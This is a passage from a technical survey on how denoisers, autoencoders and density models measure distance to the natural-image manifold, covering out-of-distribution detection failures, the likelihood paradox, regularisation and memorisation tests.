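log p_σ(x) = −D(x)² / (2σ²) + log p₀(x₀) − ((n − d)/2) log(2πσ²) + H(x) + o(1).

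Here D(x) is the distance from x to the manifold, x₀ is the nearest point on it, p₀ is the density along the manifold, and H(x) depends on the manifold's curvature. By the exact formula, the residual is σ² times the gradient. Its first term is x₀ − x, the step from x to the nearest point, and the rest is of order σ². *Provably Learning Diffusion Models under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2026) likewise states that, for diffusion models at low noise, the denoised image is the nearest point on the manifold plus a correction proportional to the noise variance.

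The distance term grows like 1/σ² as the noise shrinks, while the density term stays the same size. A denoiser must therefore get the distance almost exactly right before its residuals contain usable information about density. Li and colleagues proved that samples end up on the manifold if the error in the score grows more slowly than 1/σ², but that getting their frequencies right requires the error to vanish. A diffusion model can therefore produce convincing images, and its residuals can estimate distance well, even if it gets the frequencies of those images badly wrong.

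These results describe the limit of very little noise. For practical noise levels, Permenter and Yuan (2023), in *Interpreting and Improving Diffusion Models from an Optimization Perspective*, treat denoising as approximate projection, meaning a move to the nearest point of the manifold. They assume that

‖r(x) − x₀‖ ≤ η D(x), with η < 1,

whenever σ√n is within a fixed factor of D(x).

The condition on σ√n comes from the geometry of Gaussian noise, which in n dimensions nearly always has a length close to σ√n. Only about √(d/n) of that length runs along a d-dimensional manifold. With n = 3,072 and d = 20, this is 8%, so adding noise moves an image almost straight off the manifold by a distance of about σ√n. A network trained to remove noise of level σ therefore gets hardly any training inputs at other distances. An adversarial perturbation that changes every coordinate by 8/255 has a length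 of √n × 8/255, so if it pointed straight off the manifold, the matching noise level would be 8/255, or about 0.031.

*A Geometric Understanding of Denoising Autoencoder with Applications to Image Denoising* (2026) derives a bound on a denoising autoencoder's squared error. The bound includes the noise along the manifold, which no denoiser can remove, and a term for noisy images that land too far from the manifold to have a unique nearest point on it. The manifold's reach is the greatest distance within which every point has a unique nearest point. The midpoint between two clusters lies at this limit, and the distance to the data is greatest there even though the residual is zero.

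The residual is therefore a good estimate of distance if the data are thin compared with σ, σ√n roughly matches the distance, and the input lies well within the reach. A photograph may not meet the first condition, because Guth and colleagues found that some textured images have neighbourhoods with nearly as many dimensions as pixel space. Most of the noise around such an image runs along the manifold, so the denoiser cannot separate it from natural detail.

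Permenter and Yuan checked their assumption on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 runs of a diffusion sampler. The relative error η was at most 0.1, and σ√n stayed within a factor of two of the true distance. However, they used the training set as the manifold and calculated the best denoiser for that set from its formula, so their result concerns distances to training images. The points they tested also came from the sampler. They found no problems midway between two images, but an attacker might aim for such points. The argument about random noise also doesn't apply to an adversarial perturbation, which may have the same length but run mostly along the manifold.

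### Networks that learn the distance

Matching σ to the distance is awkward when the distance is the unknown. Some researchers instead train a network to output the distance D(x) directly. Away from the manifold, the gradient of a true distance has length 1 wherever the nearest point is unique, and the nearest point is

x₀ = x − D(x)∇D(x).

Bar, Mor Yosef and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Image Restoration via Merging the Manifold Hypothesis*, train such a network together with an autoencoder. They use D² as an energy, but it is zero everywhere on the manifold and so doesn't distinguish common images from rare ones. To account for frequency, they add a separate density estimate for the codes. In pixel space, the distance network is trained to match the autoencoder's own reconstruction error, so if the autoencoder misses the nearest point, the network learns a distance that is too large.

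A different approach is to train one network to leave data unchanged and to map every other input onto the data. Al-Jaff, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *A Non-Adversarial Approach to Idempotent Generative Modelling*, found that the gap between such a network's input and output resembled the true distance to the data in two-dimensional tests, at least near the data. But they point out that their two training conditions do not require this, since a network could satisfy both by sending each unnatural input to a remote point of the data manifold. They speculate that the gap resembled the distance because neural networks tend to learn smooth functions. Near the tip of one crescent-shaped cluster, however, the network sent slightly displaced points to the other crescent, and in a test with handwritten digits it turned a damaged 9 into a 4.

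In *Distance Marching for Generative Modeling*, Wang, Mehta and colleagues (2026) use noisy copies of training images to train a network to predict a distance, giving more weight to pairs in which the clean image is close. On CIFAR-10, the predicted distance was within 5% of the reference for most samples. The reference was essentially the distance from the noisy copy back to its original, so this result shows that the network can estimate how much noise an image contains, but not that it can measure the distance from an arbitrary input to the nearest natural image.

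Wang and colleagues' test with unusual inputs is closer to what robustness researchers need. They compared CIFAR-10 images with pictures from other datasets and calculated the chance that a random outside picture gets a larger predicted distance than a random CIFAR-10 image. Guessing would give 0.5. The network scored 0.94 on photographs of house numbers but only 0.49 on close-up textures. Using an autoregressive model's probabilities instead gave 0.32 and 0.33, because the model usually assigned higher probability to the outside pictures. Learning a distance can therefore correct one failure of density models and still leave the network unable to recognise a whole category of unusual images.

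### Autoencoders that only copy

A plain autoencoder with a short code has no noise level, and its error has a simpler interpretation. The reconstruction g(f(x)) is always a point on the learned surface S, so

‖x − g(f(x))‖ ≥ min ‖x − s‖, with the minimum over all s in S.

Reconstruction error is at least the distance from the image to the learned surface. It equals that distance only if the encoder maps the image to the code of the nearest point, which ordinary training does not guarantee.

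Suppose all the data lie on the horizontal axis of a plane. The decoder turns a code z into the point (z, 0), and the encoder turns a point (u, v) into the code u + cv for some constant c. Every value of c reconstructs the data perfectly, because v is 0 for every data point. But if c = 5, the point (0, 0.2) has the code 1 and the reconstruction (1, 0). The error is about 1.02, although the point is only 0.2 from the axis.

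Training on noisy inputs removes the freedom to choose c, since any value other than 0 would turn noise in v into errors along the axis. The penalty on derivatives has the same effect, because the squared derivatives add up to 1 + c², which is smallest at c = 0. *Self-Supervised Training with Autoencoders for Visual Anomaly Detection* (2022) generalises this argument and identifies projection to the nearest point as an optimum of the penalised objective that Alain and Bengio studied.

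Without either, only variation in the training images guides the encoder. *Learning Nonlinear Projections for Reduced-Order Modeling of Dynamical Systems using Constrained Autoencoders* (2023) explains that minimising the average error encourages the encoder to find the nearest point for inputs that the training distribution covers. An adversarial example may not be one of those inputs. Even for inputs that are covered, the encoder may not find the nearest point, because its architecture may be unable to express the right function, as *Geometric Autoencoders* (2023) notes.

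An input may also have more than one nearest point on the decoder's surface. For example, all the points on a circle are equally near to its centre, but an encoder must pick one. *Is an encoder within reach?* (Hauschultz and Detlefsen, 2022) therefore estimates the reach of the decoder's surface around each input to determine which codes are trustworthy, and uses the estimate during training to favour surfaces on which nearest points are more often unique.

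One can tighten the upper limit by starting from the encoder's code and searching for one with a smaller error. The search may get stuck before it finds the nearest point, so the result is still an upper limit. Even the exact distance to the learned surface may differ from the distance to the image manifold by as much as the Hausdorff distance between the two, which is unknown.

### Four quantities compared

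Measuring the distance to the nearest training image instead requires no learned surface. But this measure favours altered copies of training images over new photographs, and in high dimensions a few training images can be the nearest ones to almost every input. When Wang and colleagues matched nearly pure noise to the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, eight low-contrast images accounted for 92.8% of the matches, and one of them alone for 62.2%.

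| Quantity | What it measures | What it requires | When it is small for an unnatural image | When it is large for a natural image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual of a denoiser | Steepness of the log-density of noisy images, multiplied by σ² | A denoiser and a noise level | The image lies midway between two kinds of image | The image has fine detail that the denoiser removes |
| Distance to the learned surface | Departure from what the decoder can produce | A decoder and the nearest code, for which an encoder gives only an upper limit | The surface includes unnatural images | The surface lacks that kind of image |
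| Distance to the nearest training image | Difference from one stored image | The training images | The image is a slightly altered training image | The photograph is new |
| Negative log-density | Improbability per unit of volume in pixel space | A normalised density model | The image is blank or very smooth | The image is full of dense texture |

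## When inputs far from the data are reconstructed well

An autoencoder can reconstruct an input almost perfectly even if nothing like it was in the training data. Training reduces the error on the training images but doesn't stop the network from reproducing other inputs too. This undermines any method that uses reconstruction error to recognise unusual inputs, such as the defence MagNet, which rejects inputs with a large error. Similarly, density models often assign higher density to unfamiliar kinds of images than to the kind they were trained on.

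### Zero error at any distance

Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, prove that some inputs have zero error however far they are from all the data. They start with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the k directions in which the data vary most and projects each point onto the flat surface that these directions span. Let the columns of a matrix V be those directions, each of length 1 and perpendicular to the others, so that VᵀV is the identity matrix. If the data are centred on zero, the reconstruction of a point a, written as a row of numbers, is aVVᵀ. Now take any k numbers c and let a = cVᵀ. Then

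aVVᵀ = cVᵀVVᵀ = cVᵀ = a,

so the error is zero. Starting at the outer edge of the projected data and moving outwards along the surface, one can get as far as one likes from every data point without any increase in error.

A linear autoencoder has the same problem. At its best solution, the encoder multiplies by VC, for some invertible matrix C, and the decoder multiplies by C⁻¹Vᵀ. Together they multiply by VVᵀ, as PCA does. Longer training cannot help because the failure occurs at the optimum.

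Suppose all the training points have the form (t, t), with t between 0 and 1. The best code for a point (u, v) is (u + v)/2, and the decoder turns a code z into (z, z). The input (100, 100) has the code 100 and zero error, although the nearest training point, (1, 1), is about 140 away. The input (0.5, 0.7) is only 0.14 from the line of training points, but a detector based on reconstruction error would rank it as more unusual than (100, 100) because its error is 0.14.

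Pixel values have a limited range, so no legal image can be arbitrarily far from the data. But a legal image can still be well outside the data and be reconstructed well. If t only ran from 0.4 to 0.6, the legal input (1, 1) would still have zero reconstruction error.

### Extrapolation and interpolation in nonlinear networks

Most modern autoencoders use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. In the example above, a ReLU unit could compute the same code, because (u + v)/2 is never negative for the training data. The input (100, 100) would still have zero error, but (−100, −100) would get the code 0 and an error of about 141. Larger networks have regions beyond the edge of the data where no unit switches on or off. The network is linear there, so it may keep reproducing its input far from the data.

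Bouman and Heskes trained small autoencoders with a one-value code on two-dimensional data. With ReLU units, a network trained on a single cluster reconstructed a region well outside it almost perfectly, with lower error than in much of the area the data occupied. Networks trained on points along a curve extrapolated in the same way. Sigmoid units, which level off for large inputs, largely prevented this extrapolation, but they did not prevent interpolation between clusters. A sigmoid network trained on two clusters reconstructed a strip between them better than it reconstructed many of the training points.

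They found both failures in convolutional autoencoders trained on a few MNIST digits, again with a code of only two values. They decoded a grid of codes and passed each image back through the autoencoder. In a network trained on the digits 4, 5 and 7, a code beyond the edge of the training codes produced an image that resembled none of the three. Its reconstruction error was 0.014, while the lowest error for any training image was 8.47. In a network trained on 0 and 1, a code between the codes for the two digits produced a blend of both with an error of 0.022, while the lowest error for any training image was 1.61.

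These comparisons somewhat overstate the problem. The decoder generated every image in the search, so each one already lay on the learned surface, while real digits vary in more than two ways. An encoder that inverted the decoder would reconstruct all such images better than any real digit. These images count as failures only if they are not plausible digits. Another low-error region, next to the training codes for 1, contained an uncommon diagonal 1 that a detector should accept.

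The failures also varied with the choice of digits and the random initial weights, and some low-error regions disappeared after one pass through the data and returned after the next. The experiments show that such regions can exist even with a very short code, but not how common they are.

### A surface that is too broad or too narrow

*When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (Yamaç, Mustu et al., September 2026) proposes a geometric account of these errors. It approximates each kind of normal data by a flat surface, and the network should learn the union of these surfaces. The join of the surfaces also includes every sum of points from different surfaces, while their meet includes only the points that all the surfaces share.

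Suppose there are two kinds of normal data in three dimensions, one along the first axis and one along the second. The union is the two axes, the join is the plane that contains them, and the meet is the origin. If the network learns the whole plane, the point (0.7, 0.7, 0) has zero error although it is 0.7 from either axis, while (0, 0, 0.7) still has an error of 0.7. Yamaç and colleagues call this failure join blindness. If the learned surface instead shrinks towards the origin, which they call meet preference, normal points such as (0.7, 0, 0) get large errors. A linear autoencoder that reproduces both axes must also reproduce the plane, so only a nonlinear one can learn the axes alone.

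The argument assumes that the network sends every input to the nearest point on its surface, which ordinary training does not guarantee. Yamaç and colleagues apply it to both failures that Bouman and Heskes describe, but it fits interpolation better than extrapolation. The point (100, 100) lies on the same straight line as the training data, so it would count as normal under an account based on unbounded flat surfaces.

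One prediction is that an unusual input will escape detection if it lies in the join, however unlike the normal data it looks. Yamaç and colleagues tested this on MNIST with 4, 5 and 7 as the normal digits. As they predicted, images of 8 had large reconstruction errors, while images of 1 had small ones. The 1s stood out only in the errors of a second autoencoder, trained to reconstruct the codes of the first.

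Bouman and Heskes measured detection by AUROC, the chance that an unusual input scores higher than a normal one (0.5 for guessing). Their autoencoder with two latent values scored 0.866, so it detected most unusual digits despite the gaps in its coverage. Increasing the latent size to nine raised the score to 0.893, as one would expect if the original surface was too narrow.

Their remedy, called push–pull, uses corrupted copies of normal images. It pulls each reconstruction towards the clean original, as a denoising autoencoder does, and also penalises reconstructions that stay too close to the corrupted copy. Push–pull alone raised the score only to 0.897, and adding the second autoencoder, masking and a sparsity penalty raised it to 0.929.

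A surface that is too narrow can even reverse the ranking. A VAE trained on sharp photographs reconstructed strongly blurred ones better than sharp ones, with about a ninth of the squared error, because its reconstructions also lacked fine detail. Its average AUROC on blurred images was 0.133. Push–pull scored 0.889, but its training had included artificial blur. In a fairer test on rain and underwater images, which were absent from training, push–pull scored 0.946 and 0.967, against 0.440 and 0.295 for a plain autoencoder. However, the theoretical guarantee covers only the neighbourhood of the corruptions used in training, so an attacker could search elsewhere. On CIFAR-10, with one class treated as normal and the others as unusual, the best version averaged only 0.717.

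### The likelihood paradox

A model can also assign high density to images far from its training data, even though density, unlike reconstruction error, must integrate to 1 and so cannot be high everywhere. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* by training a normalising flow on CIFAR-10. A normalising flow is a reversible network that turns an image into an equal number of random values and gives its exact density. The flow averaged 3.464 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 test images but only 2.389 on photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. Fewer bits mean higher density, and over 3,072 dimensions the difference is about 3,300 bits. VAEs and autoregressive models had the same fault. A flow trained on house numbers, however, did not give CIFAR-10 images higher density.

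One explanation of this likelihood paradox is that house numbers are simpler images. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, start from a formula that Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem published in 2022. If P is the distribution of normal images, Q that of unusual images and p the model's density, then

E_P[log p] − E_Q[log p] = KL(Q ‖ p) − KL(P ‖ p) + H(Q) − H(P),

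where H is the entropy, a measure of how varied a distribution is. If Q has much lower entropy than P, the difference can be negative even when the model is perfect. Suppose that P is a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, Q is a Gaussian with the same centre but a tenth of the standard deviation, and the model is exactly P. Points from Q then have an average log-density about 2,200 bits higher than points from P.

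Points from Q are still not typical of P, because they lie about 5.5 from the centre, while nearly all points from P lie about 55 from it. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore proposed in 2019 to test for typicality by flagging any input whose log-density is far above or below the average for normal data.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath argued in 2021 that model error causes the paradox. CIFAR-10 contains practically no close-ups of house numbers, so an accurate model should give them almost no density. KL(Q ‖ p) would then be large enough to outweigh the difference in entropy. Low entropy therefore can't explain the paradox for this pair of datasets without model error, although it may explain why the errors favour simple images.

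Better generative models have not solved the problem. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports no strong link between a generative model's quality and its ability to detect unusual images. In one controlled example, detection improved steadily as the model was deliberately made worse. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) trained modern flows and compared several corrections in *The Signal in the Noise*. The table gives AUROC values, and each column heading names the normal data first.

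| Score | CIFAR-10 against house numbers | CIFAR-10 against faces | Faces against house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 0.105 | 0.496 | 0.179 |
| Typicality | 0.790 | 0.421 | 0.656 |
| Density corrected for compressed file size | 0.782 | 0.615 | 0.077 |
| Test of the noise values | 0.946 | 0.671 | 0.986 |

A typicality test fails when normal and unusual images have similar densities. It also flagged ordinary CIFAR-10 images with plain backgrounds because their density was exceptionally high. In the last comparison, correcting for image complexity, measured by compressed file size, gave worse results than no correction.

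A new method that runs the flow backwards, from image to noise, got the best score in each column. For a normal image, the 3,072 resulting values should look like independent draws from a standard Gaussian, and the method tests their distribution and independence. It does not work for every image, because large plain backgrounds leave visible traces in the noise even for CIFAR-10 photographs.

The way researchers resize images can also distort such comparisons. Bomatter and colleagues cite an earlier detector that scored 0.999 at distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from faces when its developers enlarged the smaller images, which blurred them, but only 0.502 when they shrank the larger ones.

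Kim and Yoon's remedy uses a separate pretrained network to judge how closely an input resembles the training images, adds more noise the weaker the resemblance, and then measures the density. The noise raises entropy, which lowers the density of unusual images. The method worked about as well when the flow received only the noise, so the useful information about the image came from the pretrained network rather than the density model. The paradox remains an active research problem, and *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (August 2026) proposes another alternative to a single likelihood score.

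### Normalised autoencoders

Another approach is to stop the autoencoder from reconstructing unusual inputs in the first place. Yoon, Noh and Park (2021), in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, do this by turning the reconstruction error ℓ(x) into an energy:

p(x) = exp(−ℓ(x)/T) / Ω,

where T is a constant and Ω makes the density integrate to 1. Alain and Bengio's objection to treating reconstruction error as an energy does not apply here, because the training makes it one. Each training step lowers the error on real images and raises it on samples from the model. If an unusual input has a low error, it has a high density under the model, so it should turn up among the samples, and its error will then rise.

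This works only if the sampling finds the distant inputs that are reconstructed well. Short random searches from training images may never reach them. Yoon and colleagues therefore start from images that the decoder produces, which tend to have low reconstruction error. In their examples, a plain autoencoder trained on MNIST also reconstructed blank images, fragments of digits and characters from other alphabets, while a normalised autoencoder with the same architecture reconstructed them badly.

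In *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection*, the CMS Collaboration (2025) tested the idea on simulated sprays of particles from collisions, each described by eight numbers. A plain autoencoder had an AUROC near 0.5, and shortening its code from six values to as few as two did not help. Detection had improved early in training, then worsened as the autoencoder kept getting better at reconstructing normal data.

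The original normalised autoencoder was unstable on these data. Even with a more stable training objective, its low-error region eventually spread beyond the normal data. The average errors on real data and on samples stayed equal, so comparing them did not reveal the problem. The Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance the samples must be moved to match the data, did rise when detection got worse. Using this distance as the training objective made training stable, and detection was at least as good as with the normalised autoencoder. The new version could also detect unusual data simpler than the normal data, which plain autoencoders often miss.

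This is difficult to apply to images because, in the worst case, the error in estimating a Wasserstein distance from N examples in n dimensions shrinks only like N^(−1/n). Halving the error takes 256 times as many examples in eight dimensions and 2^3,072 times as many in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10 images. The paper suggests averaging distances between one-dimensional projections instead, which avoids this dependence on dimension.

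### Code-space distances and scaled residuals

Keeping the autoencoder and changing the score is simpler. In the line example, (100, 100) has the code 100, while all the training codes lie between 0 and 1. A score based on distance from the training codes would therefore detect this input even though its reconstruction error is zero.

Bouman and Heskes doubt that such distances are reliable in general. An encoder maps many inputs to the same code, so an unusual input can share its code with a normal one. For example, the point (0.5, 0.7) has the same code as (0.6, 0.6). Also checking reconstruction error would catch this point. But an image between two clusters can have both a low error and a code close to normal ones, as their blend of 0 and 1 did.

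Results also depend heavily on the distance measure. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (Ho, Ginting and colleagues, 2026) uses a pretrained video autoencoder to monitor a robot that inspects gauges. With thresholds at the 90th percentile of scores for familiar videos, reconstruction error detected 49% of 53 unusual videos, and the Euclidean distance between codes detected 55%. The Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to directions in which normal codes vary little, detected all of them. But Ho and colleagues warn that it overfits easily and may reject valid videos that merely look different.

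The same weighting can improve reconstruction error. *MaRS* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2026) replaces the squared length of the residual r with rᵀΣ⁻¹r, where Σ is the covariance of the residuals for normal data. A small error in an unusual direction can then count for more than a large error in a common one. On features that a pretrained network extracted from medical images, this raised the average AUROC from 0.816 to 0.860. Unweighted PCA residuals already reached 0.850, so most of the gain only made up for the weakness of the plain autoencoder score. The weighting also cannot detect an input with zero error, because a zero residual scores zero whatever Σ is.

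### Searching for low-error inputs

Researchers who rely on reconstruction error can search for the failures directly. With a two-value code, they can decode a grid of codes, as Bouman and Heskes did. For longer codes, the same authors suggest projected gradient descent, which alternates small steps that reduce the error with corrections that keep the input within set limits. One way to state the search is

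minimise ‖x − r(x)‖² subject to 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 and ‖x − xᵢ‖ ≥ δ for every training image xᵢ.

A reasonable δ is the 99th percentile of the distances from held-out photographs to their nearest training images, so that the search cannot succeed by finding an ordinary new photograph. Good starting points include random noise and images decoded from codes that lie beyond the edge of the training codes or midway between classes. If the search finds an input with a lower reconstruction error than most held-out photographs, someone should inspect it, because it may be a rare kind of natural image. Finding nothing is weak evidence of safety, especially after a single training run, because the low-error regions vary with the initial weights.

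A second check is to move held-out photographs by known distances and plot the reconstruction error against the distance s. If the learned surface is nearly flat around a photograph and the network projects onto it, a random displacement should change the error from e to about √(e² + (1 − k/n)s²), where k is the latent size and n is the number of pixel values. For k = 128 and n = 3,072, almost all of the displacement should appear in the residual. Researchers should plot displacements towards other classes and outwards along the learned surface separately, because an average over random directions would not reveal that the error fails to rise in either case.

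The plot also shows whether the error is sensitive enough to detect adversarial perturbations. If a photograph already has an error of 5, adding a perturbation of 8/255 in every coordinate, at right angles to both the surface and the existing residual, raises the error only to about 5.3. That increase may be much smaller than the normal differences in error between photographs.

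## Setting the regularisation and the amount of training data

An autoencoder that reproduces inputs it should reject needs stronger regularisation, which is any constraint that stops a model from merely copying its input or memorising its training images. But strong regularisation also removes natural variation. If the training set is small, the model may memorise its images and treat everything else as a departure from them. Both settings affect which images the model treats as natural, so they can change a robustness study's result even if the classifier and the attack stay the same.

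### How regularisers change the reconstruction

Let r(x) be the reconstruction of an input x. If x moves slightly in some direction and r(x) moves with it by the same amount, the derivative of r in that direction is 1 and the model preserves the variation. If r(x) doesn't move, the derivative is 0 and the model erases it. In Alain and Bengio's account of training, regularisation pushes the derivatives towards 0 everywhere, while the reconstruction error keeps them near 1 in the directions in which the training images vary.

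A code of k values can preserve at most k directions around any image. PCA fully preserves the same k directions around every image and erases the rest, while a nonlinear autoencoder can preserve different directions around different images.

Added noise acts gradually. Suppose the data have variance s² in some direction and a linear network multiplies every displacement in that direction by a. If training adds noise of variance σ² to the input, the average squared error is

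(1 − a)²s² + a²σ².

The first term is the natural variation that the network loses, and the second is the noise that it lets through. The sum is smallest at

a = s² / (s² + σ²).

| Variance of the data in a direction | Kept at σ² = 0.0001 | Kept at σ² = 0.01 | Kept at σ² = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99% | 99% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 50% | 1% |
| 0.0001 | 50% | 1% | 0.01% |

A direction with variance 0.01 keeps 99% of its displacement at σ² = 0.0001 but only 50% at σ² = 0.01. Strong noise erases low-variance directions, which may contain information that a classifier needs.

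Weak noise can cause the opposite problem, in which the network learns to copy any input. In a direction in which the data do not vary, the best value of a is 0, but copying the input there adds only σ² to the squared error. With σ² = 10⁻⁸, copying all 3,072 directions of a CIFAR-10 image adds about 0.00003, and an error this small has little effect on training.

### Noise and the derivative penalty

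Instead of adding noise, one can penalise the derivatives of r directly. With little noise, the two methods are equivalent. Let J be the matrix of all the derivatives of r at x, so that r(x + ε) ≈ r(x) + Jε for a small noise vector ε. The average squared error on noisy inputs is then

E‖r(x) + Jε − x‖² = ‖r(x) − x‖² + 2(r(x) − x)·E[Jε] + E‖Jε‖².

The middle term is zero because the noise averages to zero. The last term is σ²‖J‖², where ‖J‖² is the sum of the squares of all the entries of J. Training with noise therefore minimises

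‖r(x) − x‖² + σ²‖J‖² + o(σ²),

which is the ordinary reconstruction error plus a derivative penalty of weight σ². For a linear network the equivalence is exact at any noise level, so the table above applies to both methods.

For a nonlinear network, the expansion also has a curvature term of order σ², multiplied by r(x) − x. Alain and Bengio assume that this difference vanishes as the noise does, but a short code keeps r(x) away from x however little noise there is. The equivalence also fails for strong noise, because the penalty depends only on the derivatives at the training images, while noise with σ = 0.1 moves the inputs about 5.5 away from those images in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10.

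Some autoencoders are trained with a penalty on only the encoder's derivatives, but this does not stop them from copying every input. The encoder can multiply its input by 0.001, which makes its derivatives tiny, and the decoder can multiply the code by 1,000 to recover the input. Tying the decoder's weights to the encoder's prevents this, as does penalising the derivatives of r as a whole.

### The variational penalty and quantised codes

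A VAE adds noise to the code instead of the image. *Taming Sampling Perturbations with Variance Expansion Loss for Latent Diffusion Models* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) derives the effect for a small noise variance v. The noise increases the average squared error by about v times the sum of the squared derivatives of the decoder, so it penalises a decoder whose output changes sharply with the code. The network could also lower the error by reducing v to zero, but the KL term prevents this by keeping the distribution of codes for each image close to a standard Gaussian.

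In a linear VAE trained on the squared error plus a variational penalty of β times the KL term, the best solution keeps a fraction 1 − β/(2s²) of a displacement along a direction in which the data have variance s², if s² is greater than β/2, and nothing otherwise. With β/2 = 0.01, it keeps half of a displacement along a direction of variance 0.02 and none along a direction of variance 0.01. A denoiser with σ² = 0.01 would keep 67% and 50% of these displacements. The variational penalty therefore has a sharp cut-off, and a VAE may use fewer directions than its latent size allows.

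Most latent diffusion models set β to a tiny value, such as 10⁻⁶, because a larger one harms reconstruction. Li and colleagues point out that the noise in the code then becomes negligible, so the penalty hardly regularises. In their two-dimensional example, the codes collapsed into a thin set, and small sampling errors moved a code outside it, where the decoder produced bad outputs. The model had a lower reconstruction error than their alternative, which rewards larger code noise, but its samples were worse. A search for adversarial examples among the codes of such a model could leave the usable set just as easily.

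Quantisation rounds the code to the nearest entry in a finite list. The decoder can then produce only finitely many images, so the learned surface is a set of separate points, possibly an enormous number of them. A small change to the input either has no effect or makes the reconstruction jump. If the code has steps of 0.2, for instance, a displacement of 0.09 from a permitted value is rounded to zero, while one of 0.11 is rounded to 0.2. The derivative of r is zero almost everywhere, so it cannot be used to find which directions the model preserves. One has to measure the effect of displacements of realistic size instead.

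### Regularisation by the architecture

The network's architecture also regularises, even if nobody intended it to. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) analysed the derivatives of trained denoisers. Around each image, the network behaved much like the linear denoiser above, shrinking some directions more than others. These directions changed with the image, and the ones the network preserved were wave-like patterns that followed contours or filled smooth regions.

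The preference for these patterns comes partly from the network. Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained a denoiser on a single face at different brightness levels, which form a one-dimensional set. The best denoiser would preserve only the change in brightness, but the network also preserved some wave-like patterns. In another test, they applied the same random rearrangement to the pixels of 100,000 faces. The ideal denoiser would be just as accurate on the rearranged faces, because the rearrangement can be undone, but the network did much worse on them. Changing the architecture therefore also changes the regularisation, whatever the value of σ.

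### Memorisation

With a finite training set, the best denoiser outputs a weighted average of the training images, and the nearest one can dominate it. Suppose σ = 0.5 and the squared distances from a noisy input to two training images are 50 and 60. The nearer image gets exp(20), or about 500 million, times as much weight as the other. At low noise, the denoiser therefore returns the nearest training image. A network that minimised its training error perfectly would memorise the training images and be useless as a model of images in general.

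Plain autoencoders can memorise too. *Memorization in Overparameterized Autoencoders* (Radhakrishnan, Yang and colleagues, 2018) studies networks with more than enough weights to fit their training images exactly. If a linear network of this kind starts with its weights at zero, it learns to project every input onto the set of weighted sums of the training images. With 100 training images, its reconstructions vary in at most 100 directions, so the number of images limits the reconstructions as a latent size would.

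Deep networks went further, pulling inputs towards individual training images. A 14-layer network trained on 20 MNIST digits turned arbitrary inputs into one of those digits in a single pass. A convolutional network did the same with ten CIFAR-10 images, one from each class. But a single linear convolutional layer with one filter, trained on one image, provably preserves every direction. The architecture can therefore determine whether a network trained with this objective returns only training images.

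Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2019), in *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory*, trained a ten-layer autoencoder on 500 ImageNet photographs (64 by 64 pixels) until the error was below 10⁻⁸. Each photograph became an attractor, meaning that any input sufficiently close to the photograph converges to it when passed through the network repeatedly. They found no attractors other than the training images when they started from 40,000 test photographs and 20,000 images of random noise. They obtained similar attractors with 2,000 MNIST digits and with 1,000 black-and-white CIFAR-10 images.

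This kind of memorisation can be hard to notice. On MNIST test digits, the output of one pass through the network could look almost identical to the input, although repeated passes ended at a training digit. If each pass removes 1% of the remaining distance to a training image, the first reconstruction looks faithful, but less than 1% of the original distance remains after 500 passes. A low error on held-out images therefore doesn't rule out memorisation.

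Memorisation can be detected by passing held-out images through the model repeatedly and checking whether they end at training images. Another test is to calculate the eigenvalues of the network's Jacobian, J, at a training image. The image is an attractor if the network reproduces it and all the eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in magnitude. Some contraction is normal, because a good denoiser also pulls inputs towards the image manifold, but contraction in directions in which natural images vary is a warning sign.

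The usual test for memorisation in image generators compares a sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest training images. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) count a sample as memorised if the first distance is less than a third of the second. The test can miss a copy if the training set contains near-duplicates of the copied image, because both distances are then small. It can also miss partial copying. When Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained a denoiser on 100 photographs of bedrooms, it generated images that combined patches from several of them.

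### The disjoint-halves test

Kadkhodaie and colleagues introduced a stronger test for denoisers. They trained two networks on non-overlapping sets of photographs and generated images from both, starting from the same random noise. The networks should produce the same images if they have learned the distribution, or images from their own training sets if they have memorised those.

The main experiment used CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, with the images reduced to 80 by 80 pixels. Each training set contained between 1 and 100,000 faces, and the researchers had removed near-duplicates. With up to 100 faces, each network reproduced its training images almost exactly. With 1,000, the samples were distorted versions of training faces. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly identical faces that were in neither training set. They also denoised training and test images equally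 accurately at every noise level.

The number of images needed depends on the resolution, the architecture and the subject. For bedrooms at 32 by 32 pixels, 20,000 images per network were enough for the networks to agree closely. Larger images needed more data, but the amount grew proportionally less than the image size. Even with 100,000 faces, the networks sometimes produced two different faces from the same noise.

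Guth and colleagues used the same test to find the near-agreement between energy models mentioned earlier. Two models trained on 100,000 photographs each gave the same image nearly the same density, but models trained on small sets gave it very different densities. Agreement on the most probable images required the most data, so checking only typical photographs could overstate how closely the models agree.

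### Training time and model size

A diffusion model reaches the lowest possible loss on a finite training set by memorising it. Bonnaire and colleagues found that an important reason networks do not memorise is that training ends first. They trained diffusion models on 128 to 32,768 CelebA faces, reduced to 32 by 32 greyscale pixels. With a network of four million weights, the samples became good after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of faces. Copies of training faces appeared only after about 300 steps per training image, which is roughly 300,000 steps for 1,024 faces and 2.5 million for 8,192.

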